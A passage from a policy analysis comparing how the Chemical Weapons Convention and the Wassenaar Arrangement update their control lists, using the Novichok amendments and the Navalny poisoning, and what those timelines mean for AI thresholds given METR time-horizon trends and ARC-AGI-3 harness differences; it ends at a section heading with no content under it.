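States adopted Russia's remaining groups of chemicals under Russia's name, in a decision whose preamble does not mention Britain. The first two groups added little to the joint proposal, but the third and fourth were new. The fourth suited Russia's argument that Western countries had also studied dangerous unlisted chemicals, and its inclusion makes the amendment look less like a response to a Russian weapon. Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, written for the Arms Control Association, reports that Russia dropped its objection after other states accepted its alternative.

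Russia's main concession was to drop the fifth group. The Secretariat's finding helped make this possible, because governments that distrusted Russia's proposal could oppose that group for a reason unrelated to who had poisoned the Skripals, and Russia knew exactly what it had to change. The three Western sponsors in turn accepted that some of Russia's entries duplicated theirs.

After the Conference, the Secretariat merged the overlapping entries, added them to Schedule 1 as items 13 to 16, and obtained registry numbers for them, including for the examples whose existence Shulgin had doubted.

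### A success of cooperation or a technical fix

Diplomat Magazine, in an article on the Russian delegation, wrote that the outcome showed Russia and the United States could still negotiate an agreement after a long confrontation. Arias said the change showed the Convention could adapt to new threats.

Kelle is more reserved about the amendment. He calls it "a temporary island of cooperation in a sea of political gridlock" and asks whether it solved the underlying compliance problems or only masked them for a time. In his account, the states could agree because they revised the list without addressing whether a party had broken the treaty. No state used the formal clarification procedure against Russia in 2018, and the new entries don't identify who had kept or used the chemicals.

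Later events support the first part of his argument, as Britain and Russia disagreed about who was responsible as much after the vote as before it. According to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, delivered in March 2026, an independent inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Russia was responsible for Dawn Sturgess's death. The UK Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026, called Russia the gravest threat to the Convention. Russia continues to reject such accusations.

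The idea that the amendment masked the dispute is less convincing. Britain never dropped the accusation, and the Conference argued over attribution in Syria the day after it changed the list. The governments most concerned about Salisbury used Article XV to update the list and pursued responsibility for the attack separately, through the British investigation and inquiry and through sanctions. The Insider's *EU sanctions six Russians over their role in poisoning of Alexei Navalny* reported in July 2026 that the EU had 31 people and six organisations under sanctions over chemical weapons.

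The simplified procedure has no step for deciding who broke the treaty. If the sponsors had insisted on naming Russia in the preamble, Russia would have had reason to force a vote, and states that doubted the evidence might have opposed the listing even though they accepted its chemistry. Keeping blame out of the decision made agreement easier, but it also limited what the agreement could achieve. A listing gives inspectors a right to know about declared facilities. It does little to stop a government that is willing to make an agent in secret, and it did not prevent the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related, unlisted agent in August 2020.

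The subject was political from the beginning, since a poisoning had prompted the proposals and both sides wanted the wording to support their account of it. The technical part was comparing each group of chemicals with the guidelines, which the Secretariat could do without deciding who was to blame. It applied the same test to the Western and Russian texts. The breadth of the families, the order in which the Council considered the proposals, and the contents of the preambles were matters for bargaining, as was the legal effect of the failed vote, even though it looked like a question for lawyers.

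This kind of technical assessment works best on questions that experts would answer much the same way whichever government employs them. The Secretariat and Britain gave the same answer about the fifth group. Russia first disagreed and then gave way, but it is hard to know whether the evidence persuaded it or it wanted the rest of its proposal adopted.

### When the change took effect

Kelle says the changes entered into force on 20 June 2020, but the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June. The OPCW's date is correct, because the Director-General notified the parties on 10 December 2019 and Article XV says changes take effect 180 days after that notification. Kelle may have counted the 180 days from 23 December, when the Secretariat issued the merged text. Kimball dates the Conference's decision to 28 November, but the decisions themselves are dated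 27 November.

In January 2020, the Secretariat sent governments guidance for four situations, depending on whether a party had already declared a facility for Schedule 1 chemicals and whether anyone worked with the new ones there. Kelle could not establish how many parties the changes affected. He infers that some were, because the OPCW added several of the chemicals to its declarations handbook and its experts checked reference data on them.

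### Proposals since 2019

No party appears to have proposed another change to the Schedules since then. The agenda items TASS listed for the November 2026 Conference included the budget, elections and the yearly implementation report, but no amendment. The dispute over Navalny has led to accusations and sanctions, but apparently not to a new entry in the Schedules.

The OPCW has updated another list, its Central Analytical Database, more often. Laboratories use the database's reference data to identify chemicals in samples. The Council can add to it by an ordinary decision, under a procedure that the Conference approved in December 1997, and the additions need not be scheduled chemicals. OPCW's *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Non-Scheduled Chemicals* (2025) records that the Council approved one such batch on 8 July 2025. An entry helps inspectors to recognise a substance but does not oblige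 anyone to declare it, which probably makes additions easier for states to accept.

The Review Conference due in 2028 may bring further changes to verification. In October 2026, Britain urged parties to use it to strengthen and update the system in light of new technology, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

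## What the rules cover while a list is out of date

Novichok agents were missing from the Schedules for the Convention's first 23 years, but using one as a weapon was illegal throughout because the Convention's ban does not depend on the Schedules. The Wassenaar Arrangement has no comparable ban covering items missing from its lists, so whether an exporter needs a licence for a new, unlisted product depends on national law.

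### A ban defined by purpose

Article II of the Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Its origin and the way someone made it make no difference. Under the general-purpose criterion, such a chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and so are its precursors. The text that the OPCW publishes allows four kinds of purpose:

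- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not rely on a chemical's toxicity;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

The types and quantities of the chemical must also fit the purpose. This gives outsiders something to check, since they can't inspect intentions. Chlorine, for example, is not on any Schedule. A waterworks may store it to disinfect drinking water, but an army that fills bombs with it has made chemical weapons. According to *Looking ahead* (2024), an unsigned essay on a blog about chemical weapons, attackers used chlorine extensively in the Syrian civil war.

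The Salisbury attack took place 27 months before the new entries took effect, but Britain could accuse Russia of a breach without waiting for the list to change. The ban had also made it less risky to keep the agents secret. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, write that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not raise them in the treaty negotiations, partly for fear of exposing intelligence sources.

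### What a listing adds

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces the rules that began to apply to the new chemicals on 7 June 2020.

| | Unlisted toxic chemical | Schedule 1 chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Use as a weapon | Banned | Banned |
| Permitted purposes | All four kinds | Research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective only |
| Quantity | Must fit the purpose | Must fit the purpose, and no more than 1 tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals per state |
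| Production | No special limits | One small facility per state, with exceptions for smaller amounts |
| Transfer abroad | No notice to the OPCW | Only to other parties, with 30 days' notice and no onward transfer |
| Inspection | Some large chemical plants | Systematic checks at declared facilities |

These limits replace some arguments about intention with questions of fact. If inspectors find 2 tonnes of a Schedule 1 agent, the state has broken the rules whatever it says the agent is for. If the agent were unlisted, inspectors would have to show that the amount did not fit the purpose the government claimed.

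Masterson (2020) writes in *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* that listing an agent obliges parties to declare and destroy it. Parties already had that duty for any stock held as a weapon. The 2020 change mainly affected parties holding the agents for permitted purposes, which may keep them but must now report them.

Even this reporting took time to begin. The Convention has no explicit timetable for declaring chemicals added to a Schedule later, so the Secretariat derived one from the existing rules. Under OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a state that was already working with the new chemicals at an undeclared facility, and meant to continue, had until 2 October 2020 to declare the facility. That was 117 days after the entries took effect and ten months after the Conference adopted them.

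Some activity can go undeclared even after a chemical is listed. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine need not declare them. Costanzi and Koblentz add that parties do not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. They give the example of Shikhany, the Soviet research centre where former insiders say chemists developed the Novichoks. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the site. Article II separately defines weapons production facilities. Its definition covers plants used since 1946, including those that made unlisted agents with no significant peaceful use, but it excludes plants with a capacity below 1 tonne a year. A small research site could therefore fall outside both sets of rules.

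### Unlisted goods and catch-all controls

An exporter in a Wassenaar state can normally ship an unlisted item without a licence, unless a national catch-all control applies. In 2003 the members agreed to require a licence for unlisted dual-use items only when the authorities tell the exporter that the goods may be for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation goes somewhat further. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item once the national authority says the item is, or may be, intended for one of three uses: chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them; military use in a country under an arms embargo; or parts for military goods exported without a licence. An exporter who knows of such a use must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence when the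 exporter has grounds to suspect such a use.

Suppose a trading company orders unlisted pumps that could be used in either a fertiliser plant or a nerve agent plant. If an intelligence service has linked the buyer to a weapons programme, the authority can write to the manufacturer and hold up the sale within days, without an agreement in Vienna. If nobody has made that link, the manufacturer can legally export the pumps.

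Buyers who want to hide an end use go through intermediaries or give a false one. Exporters have little reason to ask questions if the duty applies only when they know of a forbidden use. The Wassenaar drafting guidelines avoid entries that depend on intended use, and a catch-all control passes the difficulty of judging that use to the licensing office. Results also differ between countries because governments set different standards for what an exporter must suspect and do not share all their intelligence.

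The Convention's general-purpose criterion also depends on intention, but it makes holding a toxic chemical lawful only if the purpose is permitted, whereas a catch-all control allows a sale unless somebody knows or suspects that the purpose is forbidden. The Convention's rule is the same for all 193 parties and covers making and keeping a chemical as well as exporting it.

### The poisoning of Alexei Navalny

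On 20 August 2020, 74 days after the new entries took effect, Navalny fell ill on a domestic flight in Russia. Doctors treated him in Berlin, and Germany asked the OPCW for help on 4 September. Two days later, an OPCW team watched hospital staff take blood and urine samples, which two designated laboratories analysed.

The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) says that Navalny had been exposed to a cholinesterase inhibitor, a chemical that blocks an enzyme the nervous system needs. The inhibitor shared structural features with the chemicals in two of the 2019 entries, numbers 14 and 15, but was not on any Schedule.

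The OPCW did not publicly name the compound. Masterson reports that Koblentz, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons at George Mason University, thought the wording suggested a known Novichok agent that combined features of the two entries. These agents can be pictured as a core with a branch attached, and the 2019 additions covered two types of each but not every combination.

| | Branch X | Branch Y |
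|---|---|---|
| Core A | Entry 13: a large family | Entry 15: one compound |
| Core B | Entry 14: a large family | Not listed |

If Koblentz was right, the agent had core B and branch Y. In April 2020, four months before the poisoning, he and Costanzi had recommended listing that combination. They had already written about the gap in a September 2019 journal article, before the Conference adopted the entries.

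The gap in the list did not make the poisoning lawful. The Director-General said the findings were of "grave concern" and recalled that parties had condemned any use of chemical weapons by anyone (OPCW, 2020). The EU and Britain imposed sanctions on Russian officials that October. Russia denied involvement, and Sputnik (2020) reported that the Russian foreign ministry had called the case "essentially fantasy" and pointed out that the substance was not on the Convention's list.

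Attempts to establish who was responsible made little progress. Russia asked the OPCW for a technical visit in October 2020, but the visit never took place. The Director-General repeatedly said that a team was ready, and in a December letter he reminded Russia that the team's legal immunities required an agreement (OPCW, 2020).

A year later, Britain and 44 other parties put four points to Russia through the Convention's formal clarification procedure, which nobody had used in the Salisbury case. Russia answered within two days with a long set of documents that, according to Kelle, did not address the four points. In November 2021, 55 states repeated the request. They did not ask for a challenge inspection, and Kelle doubts one would have produced more than circumstantial evidence.

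### Families and single compounds

Listing by family would have helped in this case only if states had chosen the right family. Turning entry 15 into a family, as Costanzi and Koblentz also advised, would have covered more compounds with core A and branch Y. But that family would still have excluded the agent that Koblentz suspected. A family entry covers the kinds of variation its drafters had in mind, and the drafters in 2019 left one combination uncovered.

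Within those lines, the rules can cover an enormous number of compounds. Kelle gives a calculation for the families in the joint Western proposal, whose molecules have four places where chemists can attach a chain of up to ten carbon atoms. There are 879 such chains, excluding rings. Two of the places can also hold a single hydrogen atom, giving 880 options each. The other two are interchangeable, so they allow 879 × 880 ÷ 2 = 386,760 pairs. Multiplying 880 × 880 × 386,760 gives about 300 billion structures. Including rings and salts would remove any limit. The corresponding groups in Russia's proposal allowed only one or two carbon atoms in each place and covered seven compounds in total.

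The narrow version is easier to get around, but the broad one covers the untested compounds to which Russia objected in 2019. Broad coverage did little harm in the case of Novichoks, because the OPCW's scientific advisers apparently found no peaceful use for them, as Costanzi and Koblentz report. It would do much more harm for chemicals with useful relatives. Schedule 1 rules out all industrial and agricultural use, so listing a family that included a pesticide would ban farmers in 193 countries from using it. Some insecticides and medicines act on the same enzyme as nerve agents, and several are carbamates, the class in entry 16. Costanzi and Koblentz want states to list more carbamates, but those entries would have to be drafted more narrowly than the Novichok families were.

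Precursors raise the same problem. In *Next Steps in Expanding the Chemical Weapons Convention Schedules*, Costanzi (2022) told the Conference that the 2019 additions included no precursors for the new agents. He recommended listing families wherever possible, but warned that precursors often have legitimate uses, so states should draft the entries to limit the effect on peaceful chemistry. Law in Action's *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals* reports Koblentz as saying that governments resisted listing Novichoks for years partly because they feared having to regulate the ingredients too.

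Families are also harder to apply. A customs officer can look up a single compound by name or registry number, but a family of 300 billion is too large to list by name. Kelle writes that a chemist may find it straightforward to compare a molecule with the family's description, but most people who enforce the rules are not chemists. *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare* (Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt, 2021) proposes software that would do the comparison. Kelle replies that such tools must first work for non-specialists, and that states have yet to decide how to evaluate them.

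### Whether a list can wait

Kelle concludes from the Navalny case that "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete". This could be a reason to worry less about slow revision, on the following argument:

1. A general prohibition covers the dangerous items that the list omits.
2. Officials can recognise such an item when they come across it.
3. Somebody enforces the prohibition when a state breaks it.
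4. States therefore lose little by taking years to revise the list.

The claim about coverage holds for chemicals, and Kelle does not dispute it. He does worry that the ban could erode, because its negotiators were thinking mainly of wars between states, and because repeated assassinations might make toxic chemicals look like acceptable tools. He asked parties to reaffirm at the May 2023 Review Conference that the criterion applies beyond war, but the meeting ended without an agreed final document. The parties have clarified the ban in other ways. *Looking ahead* cites a 2021 Conference decision that police may not use aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system, which closed a possible loophole without adding to any Schedule.

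An agent missing from the Schedules can escape attention until somebody uses it. According to *Looking ahead*, inspectors concentrate on scheduled chemicals in routine work, and the tests that laboratories must pass to keep their designation are also based on those chemicals. Laboratories quickly identified the unlisted agents used in attacks in 2018 and 2020, but they had samples from victims and a reason to look.

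The argument is weakest on enforcement. After the Navalny poisoning, parties imposed sanctions and asked questions, but could not make Russia answer them. Any single party can request a challenge inspection, but by November 2024 none had done so. A longer list would not have solved this, because a list relies on the same governments to declare what they hold. Faster revision helps more with tracking agents in states that obey the rules, where the danger is theft or careless export.

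A delay in updating the Chemical Weapons Convention's Schedules leaves the parties with less information about who holds an agent, but the ban still applies. The Wassenaar Arrangement lacks this protection because no general prohibition covers what its lists omit, and a later listing cannot bring back goods that have already been exported.

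## How long each procedure takes, against the pace of AI

How much a list leaves out depends partly on how long states take to change it. That time includes the wait before a government proposes a change, the time states take to decide, and the time before the decision binds anyone. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets deadlines for most of the steps after a proposal, and the Wassenaar Arrangement follows a yearly calendar. Neither limits how long a gap can exist before a government proposes to close it.

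### The Convention's deadlines

A change to the Schedules takes at most 360 days if no party objects and the Director-General notifies the parties promptly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, the Council has 90 days, the parties then have 90 days to object, and the change takes effect after another 180 days. The Director-General's 60 days fall within the Council's 90, so they don't add to the total.

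The Novichok proposal by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands took 600 days.

| Step | Time allowed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days from receipt | 59 days |
| Council's recommendation | 90 days from receipt | 90 days |
| Russia's objection | 90 days from the recommendation | 85 days |
| Conference's decision | Next session | 232 days from the objection |
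| Notification to the parties | No deadline | 13 days |
| Entry into force | 180 days from notification | 180 days |

The Conference adopted the proposal 407 days after its submission. Without Russia's objection, the silence period would have ended on 14 April 2019, so the objection delayed approval by 227 days. Adding the 13 days before notification gives the full difference of 240 days, or about eight months, from the uncontested path.

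Governments and officials used nearly all the time they had at each of the first three steps. Russia's own proposal moved at a similar pace at first. It was evaluated 60 days after the Secretariat received it, and the Council voted on day 87. Burundi objected only six weeks after the vote, but the early objection saved no time because the Conference did not meet until November. Russia's proposal took 363 days from submission to decision and 556 to entry into force.

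How long an objection delays a proposal therefore depends on when the Conference next meets. If the silence period ends shortly before a regular session, an objection may add only a few weeks. If it ends just after one, the proposal may wait almost a year, and the whole procedure could take about 725 days. A special session could shorten that wait.

The parties can also shorten the last step, as they did for Libya's factory at Rabta. That amendment took effect 199 days after Libya proposed it and 19 days after the silence period ended. Article XV has no similar exception for the silence period, so the parties would still have 90 days to object even if the Council recommended a change on the day it received the proposal.

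Governments may take longer to apply a change than the treaty allows. Canada co-sponsored the Novichok proposal, yet *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (Canada Treaty Series, 2023) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the changes came into force for Canada, 243 days after the date the OPCW set for all parties. The delay probably reflects steps under Canadian law. Inspectors also received information in stages. Parties had until 2 October 2020 to declare the work they planned for 2021, but the first yearly declarations of past work with the new chemicals were due on 31 March 2021, 897 days after the proposal.

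### The wait for a proposal

The three governments submitted their proposal 226 days after the Salisbury attack, which prompted the change, and the list changed 826 days after the attack. The proposal came more than 21 years after the Convention entered into force, a much longer period than all the later steps combined.

Costanzi and Koblentz identified the missing combination of molecular features in September 2019, and seven years later no party appears to have proposed adding it.

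Wassenaar members have a set date for proposals every year, which encourages them to submit some. They submitted 102 in 2019, while the Convention's simplified procedure appears to have produced only four changes since 1997, counting the two Novichok decisions separately. The comparison is uneven because the Wassenaar lists cover far more kinds of item, many of their numbers go out of date, and the Convention's general-purpose criterion makes adding a missing chemical less urgent. Still, a government that has to prepare for a yearly review is more likely to look for outdated entries than one that must start a special procedure.

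### From the Plenary to national law

Wassenaar proposals are due in February and the Plenary decides around the start of December, so a successful proposal takes at least nine months. A government that notices a problem in March, just after the deadline, would normally wait until the following year's review and get a decision about 21 months later. The schedule can also be interrupted, as when the pandemic kept the Plenary from meeting in 2020 and 2021. It next met on 30 November and 1 December 2022, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). It met again on 30 November 2023, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023), and in early December in each of the next two years.

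A decision then has to pass into national or EU law before it affects exporters.

| Plenary | Where | Rule took effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | United States | 20 May 2011 | About 5 months |
| 2–3 December 2014 | United States | 21 May 2015 | 169 days |
| December 2018 | United States, some emerging technologies | 23 May 2019 | Over 5 months |
| December 2018 | United States, remaining changes | 11 September 2020 | 21 months |
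| 4–5 December 2024 | European Union | 15 November 2025 | 345 days |
| 3–4 December 2025 | European Union | 20 November 2026 | 351 days |

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2010 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2011) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) followed a similar timetable. For the 2018 decisions, the agency put some of the new controls on emerging technologies into force in May 2019 and published the rest almost 16 months later, in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020). A government can evidently move faster on the changes it considers urgent. The rules of 2011, 2015 and 2020 all took effect on the day of publication, so the delay came from preparing them.

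In the EU, Parliament and the Council also have two months to object to an update. Either can extend that period by two months, according to National Law Review. Most of the delay in 2026 came before this step. The Commission announced the update 284 days after the Plenary, and it took effect 67 days later. If either institution had extended the period, the changes agreed in December 2025 might not have reached EU exporters until January 2027, after the next Plenary.

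If a government submitted a proposal at the end of February 2025 and the Plenary adopted it that December, it became EU law about 630 days after submission. That is a month longer than the Novichok amendment took, even though nobody blocked the proposal. At the American pace of 2014 and 2015, the same route would take about 450 days. Makers of industrial lasers had to keep applying for licences for 351 days after the Wassenaar states had agreed to drop the requirement. When a change adds a control, exporters can keep selling the item without a licence until the change becomes law.

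### Measuring the growth of AI capability

A widely used measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model is expected to succeed at half the time. METR measures length by how long a human expert needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%.

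Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon of leading models doubled about every four months in METR's original chart. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons with a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. It added the notice on 8 May 2026, when it published a result for an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it.

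METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer tasks, and the exponential trend continues on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR staff asked models to design new evaluations, they found none of the results useful, though they rated the best recent models "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

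### Whether progress is faster or slower than the trend

Earlier that month, METR had published the results of eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, but called that figure very uncertain.

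Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

The entrepreneur and writer Ramez Naam thinks the METR chart greatly overstates what AI can do at work. He argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with automatic scoring favour tidy tasks. Data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on their employees' real work, and he finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

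OpenAI's figures clearly support him on the level of ability, but less clearly on its growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The length of research task that agents complete half the time was therefore around two to four hours in October, far below the 16 hours at which METR's tests stop being reliable.

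In both months, the success rate was 10 or 11 percentage points lower on tasks twice as long. Over the seven months, the success rate in each band of task length rose by 22 or 23 points, about as much as it would fall if task length doubled twice. These figures suggest that the length of task AI can complete at a given success rate doubled roughly every three to four months, close to METR's trend. But this estimate uses only two bands of task length, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

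### What grows during a revision

Taking four months as 120 days, the time horizon would grow by the following factors while states revised a list.

| Procedure | Days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabta change, proposal to force | 199 | 3 times | 5 times |
| Convention, uncontested, all deadlines used | 360 | 8 times | 16 times |
| Novichok joint proposal, to force | 600 | 32 times | 107 times |
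| Wassenaar proposal, to EU law | 630 | 38 times | 135 times |

If a model's horizon was 16 hours when a government proposed a limit, an eightfold increase by the end of the uncontested procedure would bring it to 128 hours, or about three working weeks. A 32-fold increase would bring it to about 13 working weeks. Both figures are extrapolations well beyond the range in which METR trusted its measurements.

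The growth factors are not very sensitive to how analysts treat the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in a four-month doubling time would mean growth of between about 23 and 47 times over 600 days. The horizons were less robust, since a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the four-month rate, two careful analysts could therefore disagree by nearly five months about when a model had passed a limit.

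A horizon eight times as long also does not mean that a model is eight times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is much steadier, so a doubling today reflects a larger gain in capability than some early doublings did.

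### Which delay matters most

In the Novichok case, the wait for a proposal was by far the longest delay, and a faster vote could not have made up for it. The same could happen with AI if governments learn of a new capability late. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and does not evaluate every important release. Even a quick proposal would not be enough, because the remaining steps of either procedure take longer than an AI doubling.

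If states want a numerical limit to stay within a factor of two of the leading models, they must finish each revision within one doubling, which takes 120 days at the slower rate and 89 at the faster. The Rabta amendment, the quickest under the Convention, took 199 days. The 90-day silence period alone is longer than the faster doubling. A Wassenaar proposal takes about nine months just to reach the Plenary.

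States could compensate for the delay by setting the limit for the models they expect when the change takes effect, as export-control officials did for computers in the 1990s. With AI, a small mistake about the growth rate would make the limit more inaccurate. If states planned 600 days ahead for a doubling every four months, and the doubling took 89 days instead, the limit would be less than a third of what they intended. A similar mistake about computers would have left the limit only 21% too low.

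Not every threshold needs to change as the leading models improve. If an agreement restricts models that can help an untrained person make a nerve agent, that ability stays just as dangerous when better models appear, so the limit can stay where it is. Delay then matters when a danger appears that no threshold covers, or when models become too capable for the test to measure. But neither procedure is fast enough, at the current pace of AI progress, for limits that must keep up with the leading models. For those, states would need a formula or schedule that changes the number without a new decision.

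Automatic adjustment would still depend on a working measure. METR took 295 days to get from its January task set to the November update, and it needed no government's agreement. An uncontested change to the Schedules might not have taken effect in that time. For tasks that require judgement, there may be no trend to put into a formula. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects such trends to remain difficult to establish.

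## AI thresholds and the rules for changing them

Most laws that single out advanced AI models do so by the number of operations used in training, while AI companies' own safety policies rely more on what a model can do. A compute threshold stays easy to check, but the number gradually stops matching the danger lawmakers had in mind. Capability thresholds keep their meaning over time, but the test used to measure a capability can give different results for the same model, or become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between strong models.

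### What a count of operations leaves open

A developer can estimate a model's training operations in advance, so a compute threshold can apply before the model exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) chose a compute threshold mainly for this reason in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. They would prefer to limit training based on the abilities of the finished system, but nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training.

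A computing threshold needs counting rules. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that researchers disagree about whether to include only the main training run or also later improvements and the computing a model uses once in service. The number format matters too, because chips can calculate with numbers of 8, 16 or 32 binary digits (bits). Scher and colleagues count the actual number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers cannot halve the total by converting it to 16-bit operations. Changing a counting rule like this could move a model across the limit even if the limit stayed the same.

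The larger difficulty is that developers keep learning to do more with the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years, and to 10^22 after a little over four, to keep covering the same abilities. Progress also comes in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, or about two years of average progress.

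A compute threshold meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger should fall as training becomes more efficient, but one meant to cover only the few most advanced models should rise as the largest training runs grow. Two governments with different aims could therefore accept the same data and still want to move the threshold in opposite directions.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. Collectively, people can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives two results for the 2026 model on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

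The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's internal reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much a model reasons before acting.

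| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If an agreement restricted models that scored above 80%, GPT-6 Astra would be restricted at every setting under one harness and exempt at every setting under the other. On the Standard harness, the score also depended heavily on the effort setting, and the model scored higher with no reasoning than with a little. The twelve runs cost about $359,000, so a regulator would need a budget to test every new model in this much detail.

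ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models under the same conditions. A safety regulator would want to know how well a determined user could make a model perform, so it has reason to use the strongest harness available. But a model's score would then depend on the best harness anyone had built so far. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that engineers raised the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by letting it retain its reasoning and condense long conversations.

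A model could therefore cross a capability threshold months after its release, because somebody had found a better way to use it. Scher and colleagues expect that new prompting methods might have the same effect by suddenly improving an old model's results. A limit on training compute does not have this problem, because the compute used to train a model stays the same unless somebody trains it further.

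Scores from different harnesses are also easy to compare wrongly. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which the outlet itself had published, that put GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter and the lower one from the Standard harness. A treaty that gave a percentage without naming the harness would make the same mistake easy.

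### When a test wears out

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. When scores are this close to the maximum, a threshold of 90% would still cover the next model, but it could not distinguish a slightly better model from a much more dangerous one.

States would then have to agree on a new test with a new human baseline, and scores on the old test would not convert to the new scale. To set its baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play its games and took the median number of actions that successful players needed on each level. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize is now considering how its next tests could measure an AI system's ability to improve itself and to innovate without a fixed goal.

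High scores do not establish what a model can do outside the test. ARC Prize says it does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person. The games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world.

### How to score a model that cheats

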